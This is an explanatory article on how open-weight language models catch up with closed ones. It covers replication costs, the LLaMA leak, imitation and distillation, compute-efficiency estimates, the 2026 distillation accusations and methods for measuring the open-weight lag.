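The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Cottier's estimates for the original and the copy follow, with 90% ranges in brackets.

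| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, largely because Meta used newer Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient. But $6 million was still more than a university group or volunteers could usually raise. Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had publicly built a model of this class without a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million. Money could partly replace skill, since a developer with about $10 million for computing could afford failed runs and would need around four people with two years' experience of large models. With $2 million, it would need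 talent and hardware that only three to seven laboratories in the world had.

Secrecy about methods mattered much less. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings, which Cottier thinks saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by roughly two months and Meta by two weeks, and the lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These are rough guesses with wide ranges, but they suggest that hiding code and data delays a determined copier by weeks or months. GPT-3 stayed out of reach for years because its weights were private and training a new set was expensive.

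The largest laboratories benefited mainly from learning that GPT-3 worked. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and according to Cottier they lacked only the conviction that such a large model was worth building. His best guess is that learning of GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

Cottier's figure of 23 months depends on counting OPT-175B as a match for GPT-3, which is generous. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 benchmarks, which only just met his threshold, and people who had tried both models often found it much worse in practice. Some of them may have been comparing it with a newer GPT-3, since OpenAI had meanwhile trained its hosted version to follow instructions. Still, in January 2023 Cottier added a correction saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3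 overall. He had already written that he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was publicly available to download as of mid-November 2022. By that stricter standard, GPT-3 had gone two and a half years without an open match.

None of the full-size replicas of GPT-3 ran on a home computer. They matched its size as well as its design, and 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits. Users could rent the hardware, though. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM on rented chips for a day would cost $240 and produce 150 million words, for which OpenAI would have charged about $4,000. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the means and skill to set this up.

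### LLaMA leaks

Cottier left leaks out of his study because they didn't seem to have been relevant until then. A few months later, the public got a better model than any of the replicas through a leak.

Meta launched LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, for approved researchers only. It leaked on 3 March, seven days later, according to the timeline in an internal Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Willison reported that someone proposed linking to the leaked files from Meta's own public page for the LLaMA code. llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop, followed on 10 March, two weeks after the launch.

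Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. If that is right, the open-weight lag for GPT-3 was about 33 months, and the local lag was a week longer. Meta also reported that the largest LLaMA was competitive with PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model Google had announced in April 2022, which would make the open-weight lag for PaLM about 11 months.

The leak made LLaMA available, and it could run on a laptop because Meta had made it much smaller than GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text could perform as well. Cottier estimated that this alone cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by a factor of three. Meta went further and trained comparatively small models on more than a trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version had less than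 a thirteenth of GPT-3's weights, and storing each weight in 4 bits made it small enough for a laptop.

Solaiman reports that Stable Diffusion's weights had also leaked, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service. That leak mattered little because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. When LLaMA leaked, nobody outside Meta knew whether the company would ever release it publicly.

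### Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the leak. This time anyone could download it, and companies with up to 700 million monthly users could use it commercially for free. If Meta would have released Llama 2 on that date anyway, the leak gave people a capable model to run at home about four and a half months earlier. The surge of outside work on LLaMA may also have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2, in which case people would have waited even longer without the leak.

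In September 2023 the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and reported that the model beat the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on every benchmark the company tried. Stored at 4 bits per weight, Mistral 7B was small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

These releases removed the legal doubts about using LLaMA, but they did not match the closed models of the day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested the models of this period on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge. Scores on each benchmark were scaled so that the best of the era was 100, then averaged. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the inexpensive model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, scored 75.7. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, scored 39.9.

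### Alpaca, Vicuna and the cost of imitation

Imitation seemed a much faster way to catch up. A team collects a closed model's answers to a set of questions, then fine-tunes an open model to give similar answers. The team doesn't need the closed model's weights or knowledge of how its developer trained it.

Stanford's Alpaca was the first well-known example of copying a language model by training another on its answers. Stanford made it from the smallest LLaMA for under $600 and released it on 13 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released text-davinci-003, the model it copied. Willison was stunned by Alpaca's quality, but the finding that it behaved similarly to text-davinci-003 rested only on a first round of human ratings. The programmer Eric Wang then got a similar result within hours of training on a single gaming graphics card, using LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method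 that Stable Diffusion users had adopted.

Researchers at several universities released Vicuna on 30 March, four months after ChatGPT. It was a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, fine-tuned for about $300 on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Using these conversations let the team avoid OpenAI's programming interface, whose terms prohibited using the answers to build a competitor. The team had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, grade the answers, and reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

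A group at Berkeley took more care with its own model, Koala, and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. In more than half of the comparisons, people preferred Koala's answer or had no preference. Koala cost about $100 to train.

### "We have no moat"

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, concluded from these results in a memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", Warren Buffett's word for a lasting business advantage. He argued that people outside the two companies were using $100 and 13 billion weights to solve problems that Google struggled with at $10 million and 540 billion weights. Patel and Ahmad published the memo on 4 May 2023. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as its author and reported that it had been circulating inside Google since early April.

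He argued that small models would overtake large ones in the long run because people could improve them quickly. Anyone could fine-tune a small model with LoRA in less than a day, and others could build on the result. These improvements would accumulate, while a company that trained a giant model from scratch would lose them each time it started again. He thought the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He also thought licences would not stop individuals, since prosecuting them for personal use was impractical. He advised Google to work with the open developers and publish the weights of some small models.

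The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it, though he believed it was genuine, according to *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*.

### Testing the imitators

Later that May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues properly tested the claim of near-parity in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Most of them had also built Koala, so they were well placed to do it.

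The researchers fine-tuned three models, a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMAs, on ChatGPT's answers. The main dataset was broad, combining about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained on different amounts of it, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, to see whether more imitation data produced a better model. A second, narrow dataset held 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark about facts found in Wikipedia.

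About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran standard benchmarks of knowledge, factual recall and programming.

The two kinds of test disagreed. The crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On the benchmarks, broad imitation brought no improvement, and on factual recall it did harm:

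| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7-billion LLaMA, Natural Questions score | 13-billion LLaMA, Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so broad imitation widened the larger model's gap from 11 points to 16, even though people rated its answers as good as ChatGPT's.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the unmodified LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. With imitation training, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a technical point about machine learning in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but every point it made was wrong,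 while ChatGPT's answer was mostly right.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model gets its knowledge from its original training on vast amounts of text, while the imitation data was around a thousand times smaller. A few thousand examples are enough to teach tone and layout, which recur in nearly every example, but any one fact may appear once or never. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to present knowledge it already has. Training it to give answers that this knowledge doesn't support may even teach it to guess, which would fit the fall in factual scores. The researchers also suspected a simpler cause, that the training data was chatty while the test required short answers.

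The crowd workers missed the errors because they were not experts and had little time to check. The researchers had also removed programming questions from the human comparison because the workers couldn't judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the workers' ratings. These findings cast doubt on the 90% figure reported for Vicuna and on the human ratings of Alpaca and Koala.

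Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on factual questions alone closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT on that benchmark. A single skill can therefore spread by imitation well before general ability does, which matters if the skill is dangerous.

The experiment covered only simple fine-tuning and models of up to 13 billion weights, and ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training. The researchers expected imitation to work well for a team that already had a strong base model. It did for some developers in 2025 and 2026, who called the method distillation. In the experiment, scores rose steadily with the size of the base model, so the researchers advised open developers to build better base models.

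Sernau was right that outsiders could adapt a model quickly and for very little money, but he was wrong about how close their models were to ChatGPT and how they would catch up. He had expected small models to overtake giant ones. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues did so in July 2024. It was Llama 3.1, a giant model with 405 billion weights that Meta had trained from scratch.

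### The delays side by side

Each delay in the table starts at the closed model's announcement. A "match" means similar benchmark results, except for Alpaca and Vicuna, whose matches are based only on ratings by people or a model.

| Closed model | First open match | Delay | Route | Could a home computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 (August to November 2019) | 6–9 months | Replication | Yes |
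| GPT-3 (May 2020), loose match | OPT-175B (May 2022), for approved researchers | 23 months | Replication | No |
| GPT-3 (May 2020), firmer match | LLaMA, 13 billion weights (March 2023) | 33 months | Leak | Yes, a week after the leak |
| PaLM (April 2022) | LLaMA, 65 billion weights (March 2023) | 11 months | Leak | Only with unusually large memory; about 33 GB at 4 bits |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | Alpaca (March 2023), by human ratings | 3.5 months | Imitation | Yes |
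| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Vicuna (March 2023), by GPT-4's ratings | 4 months | Imitation | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (July 2024) | 16 months | Deliberate release | No; about 200 GB at 4 bits |

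## Why open-weight developers catch up

A developer that can't afford to train today's best model can usually afford to train an equally capable one later, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. It can also copy the leader's methods or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. These advantages help any follower, open or closed, but the capability reaches home users and independent hosts only if a developer that has caught up publishes its weights.

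### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Researchers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and call the total compute. Suppose the first model to reach some level of performance took C operations, a follower can afford B, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the requirement is C / r^t. The follower can match the first model once that has fallen to B:

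C / r^t = B, so t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

The wait grows slowly, with the logarithm of the compute gap. At r = 6, a developer with a tenth of the original compute waits 15 months, and one with a hundredth waits 31.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 make a good test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and labels the figure speculative. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24. C/B is therefore 11.4, and at r = 6:

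t = ln(11.4) / ln(6) = 2.43 / 1.79 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months

K2.5 arrived less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, against GPT-5's 150.0, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlap. If r was 6, matching GPT-5's performance in January 2026 would still have required about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly five times what Moonshot used, so an r of 6 does not fully explain K2.5's score.

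Some of the unexplained factor may come from the inputs to the calculation. K2.5 fell just short of GPT-5's score, which its successor K2.6 reached on 20 April 2026, 8.4 months after GPT-5's release. If K2.6 took at least as much compute as K2.5, the unexplained factor is at most about three. If OpenAI used only a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI guessed, K2.5's result needs no further explanation.

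C is also the compute the leader actually used, which may be more than it needed. Epoch AI's guess for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations, 86 times the figure for K2.5, which the formula converts to a 30-month wait. K2.5 beat Grok 4's score in less than seven months. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and followers overtake an inefficient model sooner.

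### How fast the requirement falls

The value r = 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They modelled a system's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within a generation Meta trained several sizes by the same method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

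The factor of six is shaky because it rests on twelve Llama models, and the three generations individually give factors of 5, 4 and 20, with a full range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models (those trained on another model's outputs), so the figure better describes a developer working alone than one that learns from its rivals' models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) makes the case for a much faster rate. The post comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and covers only progress in matching capabilities that other models already have. For each of a series of benchmark levels, it lists the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level, then fits a line to estimate how fast the low fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the lines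 gave a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses caution about this method because each line passes through only a handful of models and some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies these rates to the 11.4-fold gap between GPT-5 and K2.5.

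| Yearly fall in compute (r) | Basis | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, 2012–2023, initial training only | 27 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 16 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 13 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 11 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

Even an r of 60 is too low to explain K2.5, which would need about 170, and nobody proposes that as a general rate. The MIRI post estimates about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and 20 would still leave a factor of nearly three unexplained. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which would make the measured fall faster than the real one. Catching up is probably faster than r = 6 implies, but a higher r doesn't explain K2.5 by itself.

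Better algorithms may be the smaller part of r. A gain of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' fairly similar designs, and attributes much of the gain to data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter them heavily and add text that other models wrote for training.

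The benefit of a new design can also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but that is some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, a new design can be worth much more to a company with a huge budget than to a follower with a small one.

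### Why leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training helps all developers, so it doesn't by itself let those behind catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of it in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time.

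In one thought experiment, a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each have a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms first let the large company train a model with some new capability. Further improvements bring that capability within the medium-sized company's budget, and eventually the individual's. By then the same improvements have let the large company train much more capable models, so the others can match its earlier models but never its latest one.

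In practice budgets grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that compute for the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year. Suppose a follower keeps pace, always with a tenth of the leader's compute. After t years it has C × 5^t / 10 and needs C / 6^t, which gives

t = ln(10) / ln(5 × 6) = 0.68 years, or about eight months

The lag stays at eight months as long as the follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute. But open developers' compute did not keep pace in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.0 × 10^24 operations for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 5.8 × 10^24 for K2.5 eight months later, an increase of less than half. The ECI score rose from 142 to 148 between the two models. Unless the estimates miss a lot of late-stage training, most of that gain came from better data and methods, or from the use of other companies' models.

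Followers can also catch up when the leader has little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has barely improved them since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Near the ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers close the gap.

OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail but said almost nothing about GPT-4's. Pilz and colleagues thought that if leading developers kept their discoveries private, those discoveries would spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers.

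### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the details of the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper explaining how to build one.

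DeepSeek started from V3, an ordinary language model that it had already trained. The core of the method is a loop:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests.
2. The program gives each answer a score s, high if it is right and low if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (s − group mean) / group standard deviation.
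4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The method doesn't require people to write example solutions. It also doesn't need the second network that older versions of this training used to predict how well the model should do, because it uses the group average for comparison instead. As training went on, R1's reasoning grew longer because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer.

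Epoch AI estimates R1's training at 4 × 10^24 operations and, speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10^25. With a tenfold gap and r = 6, the formula predicts a lag of 15 months instead of the actual four. A smooth yearly rate describes this case poorly because the discovery brought a large gain all at once, and rivals got most of it as soon as they had worked out the method. Cloutier and colleagues see a repeating cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new technique and the gap closes as others reverse-engineer it.

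Just knowing that something works helps developers reproduce it, as it did with GPT-3. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 in seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their program scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Still, Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by copying leaders. Leaders copy from followers too, especially from open ones that publish their methods. A follower that learned a leader's secret on release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying worked as well as people suppose, they could have skipped most of those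 experiments.

Followers can also buy training materials for less by waiting. Reasoning models now train in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and the companies close behind, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. He thinks people who credit Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook these purchases.

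### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities. Before each token the teacher assigns a probability p(x) to every possible next token x, and the student assigns q(x). Training minimises

Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

summed over all x, which is zero only when the two agree. The student therefore also learns which other tokens the teacher considered and how seriously.

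Customers of a closed model normally see only the finished text. Alpaca and Vicuna were produced by training on such text, a form of imitation that people in the industry also call distillation. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, but there are disputes about distilling someone else's.

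DeepSeek showed how much a strong model's outputs can improve other models when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, produced largely with R1. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports on a hard school mathematics competition (AIME), easier competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
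|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's MATH score but only 69% of its GPQA score. That fits the 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation passes on a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge. Imitation worked far better here than it had for early models trained to imitate ChatGPT, probably because the Qwen models were stronger to begin with and the examples included R1's full reasoning.

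There is little evidence on how much distillation helps across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. A fivefold saving would be enough to explain why K2.5 arrived earlier than r = 6 predicts, since the estimate of r excluded distilled models. But K2.5's early arrival could also be explained if the guess for GPT-5's compute were five times too high, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

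Distillation has limits. A student model can't learn from a model that another developer keeps private. The student may also do well on the tests its makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. And a company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Lawfare reports that in June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers accusing Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm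 lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

By September, Anthropic was reporting larger figures. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers in all, according to a news story carried by radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

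On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow (2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at first would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

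China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply. In its first statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After several American agencies issued a joint warning in September, the ministry called the allegations groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

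Anthropic can see its customers' prompts and Claude's answers, so its logs are good evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale, but they can't show how much those answers improved anyone's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Still, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's share of the February total, at least 10 million exchanges, might come to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models.

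### Why companies give weights away

A company that has spent millions on a model can still earn money from it after publishing the weights. Moonshot, for example, sells access to K3. The model is too large for most people to run, so Moonshot loses fewer customers by publishing the weights than one might expect, and K3's licence requires big hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reported that K3's price was the highest yet for a Chinese model, though half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

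Attention is valuable to such a company. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, about a hundred times its annual recurring revenue of just over $200 million. Investors were therefore paying for its prospects, and it was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. A free model near the frontier advertises those prospects to investors, customers and recruits. Lambert suspects that the same incentive leads Chinese developers to focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, though he considers the Chinese models strong.

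Meta had different motives because it did not depend on selling access to models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect privacy, become safer when many people examine them, and let Meta benefit from outsiders' improvements. Competitors' success can also persuade companies to release their models' weights. Baidu, a Chinese search company that had favoured closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI.

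### What could widen the lag

The largest open-weight models now come mostly from China, where developers are short of chips. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. In an article on PodRocket, a writer who had spoken to most of the Chinese developers calls the makers of the largest open models "heavily resource limited" and says they have no immediate way to train at the scale American companies do.

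Under the formula, each tripling of the compute gap adds ln(3)/ln(r) years to the wait, which is seven months at r = 6 and three months at r = 60. Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage by renting data centres or smuggling chips. Huawei is also building large systems from its own chips. Its partner Moonshot has not said what hardware it used for K3. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that.

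The lag would also grow if companies that can match the frontier stopped publishing their weights. Since mid-2024 Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models openly but kept the best ones closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is also closed, although Meta says it will eventually offer open versions of its new models. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch AI index, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about the same score as Muse Spark two months earlier, so the open-weight lag at that level would have been about two months if Meta had published the weights.

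Leading developers may also keep their strongest models inside the company or offer them only to chosen customers. Followers then can't distil those models and may not know what is possible. Meanwhile, the developer can use them to speed up its own research, which Epoch AI expects to matter much more in the next few years than it does now. The published lags would miss part of the resulting delay because they start on the day a closed model becomes publicly available.

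## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the open-weight lag run from two months to well over a year, sometimes for the same model. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the same model only 71 days behind.

Both figures can be right because they measure the lag at different values of S. The 16 months run from GPT-4's release to the first open-weight model that matched it, so S is GPT-4's score. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, instead sets S at the open-weight model's score and counts back to the first day a closed model scored at least as high. Llama 3.1 405B did better than GPT-4, so he counts from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

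The results differ so much because the frontier barely moved between those two closed models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, has 128.8. At that pace, a difference of two or three points corresponds to more than a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so the same difference now corresponds to about two months.

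### Lag at release and lag today

Most recent estimates, including Raschka's, start with an open-weight model and look back to when a closed model reached the same level. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten that score, so the lag had grown by the 29 days that had passed, to 93 days.

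A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives, and then it drops. If each leading open-weight model is L days behind at release and keeps its lead for T days, then

average lag = L + T/2

The lag was 64 days on K3.1 Pro's release day and averaged 64 + 14.5 = 78.5 days over the model's first 29 days. An average over time is therefore always longer than the typical lag at release, even if both come from the same data.

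This explains some of the lowest published figures. yaroslavvb reports lags at release on another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, with a record low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. The chart includes only the 23 models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model, so it measures the lag only when open-weight models had just improved.

### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

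Epoch AI's estimate of four months is an average over time. It covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the calculation for each day goes like this:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
2. Draw a random sample from all the benchmark results, so that some results appear several times and others not at all, and recalculate every model's score from it. Repeat this many times. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and it shows how much the scores depend on which results happen to be in the data.
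3. Within each sample, compare the open-weight model with every closed model that once led the frontier. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the leading closed model was one that the open-weight model had plausibly caught up with. The lag is the number of days since then.

The final figure is the average of these daily lags.

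Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months unless the method allows for uncertainty. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April, scored 149.94, just 0.06 points below GPT-5. If catching up requires an equal or higher score, the lag that day was still eight months, counted from GPT-5's launch. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 on 20 April and cut the lag to five months, because the first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

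But the 5% rule favors open-weight models. A model that scores lower than the closed one in 95% of the samples still counts as matching it, and noisier scores make the rule easier to pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The score gap offers a way to check these figures. Over the same days the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8 ECI points on average, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, this gives

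8 / 14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months

and the range runs from six months to nine. The frontier moves in jumps, so the conversion is rough, but it agrees much better with the strict figure than with the headline. Four months is best read as a low estimate, close to the shortest lag that the uncertainty in the scores allows. Six or seven months is a better answer to the ordinary question of how long ago closed models were this good.

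### The earlier estimates

In November 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME the lag was about one year. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

Most of this drop of eight months or so must come from the change of method, rather than from open developers catching up in a single year. The October 2025 average covers the whole period from January 2023, including the models that had seemed a year behind in 2024.

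The later researchers used the ECI instead of separate benchmarks and counted near-ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126. Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, on the same index, so there was no gap for a few weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

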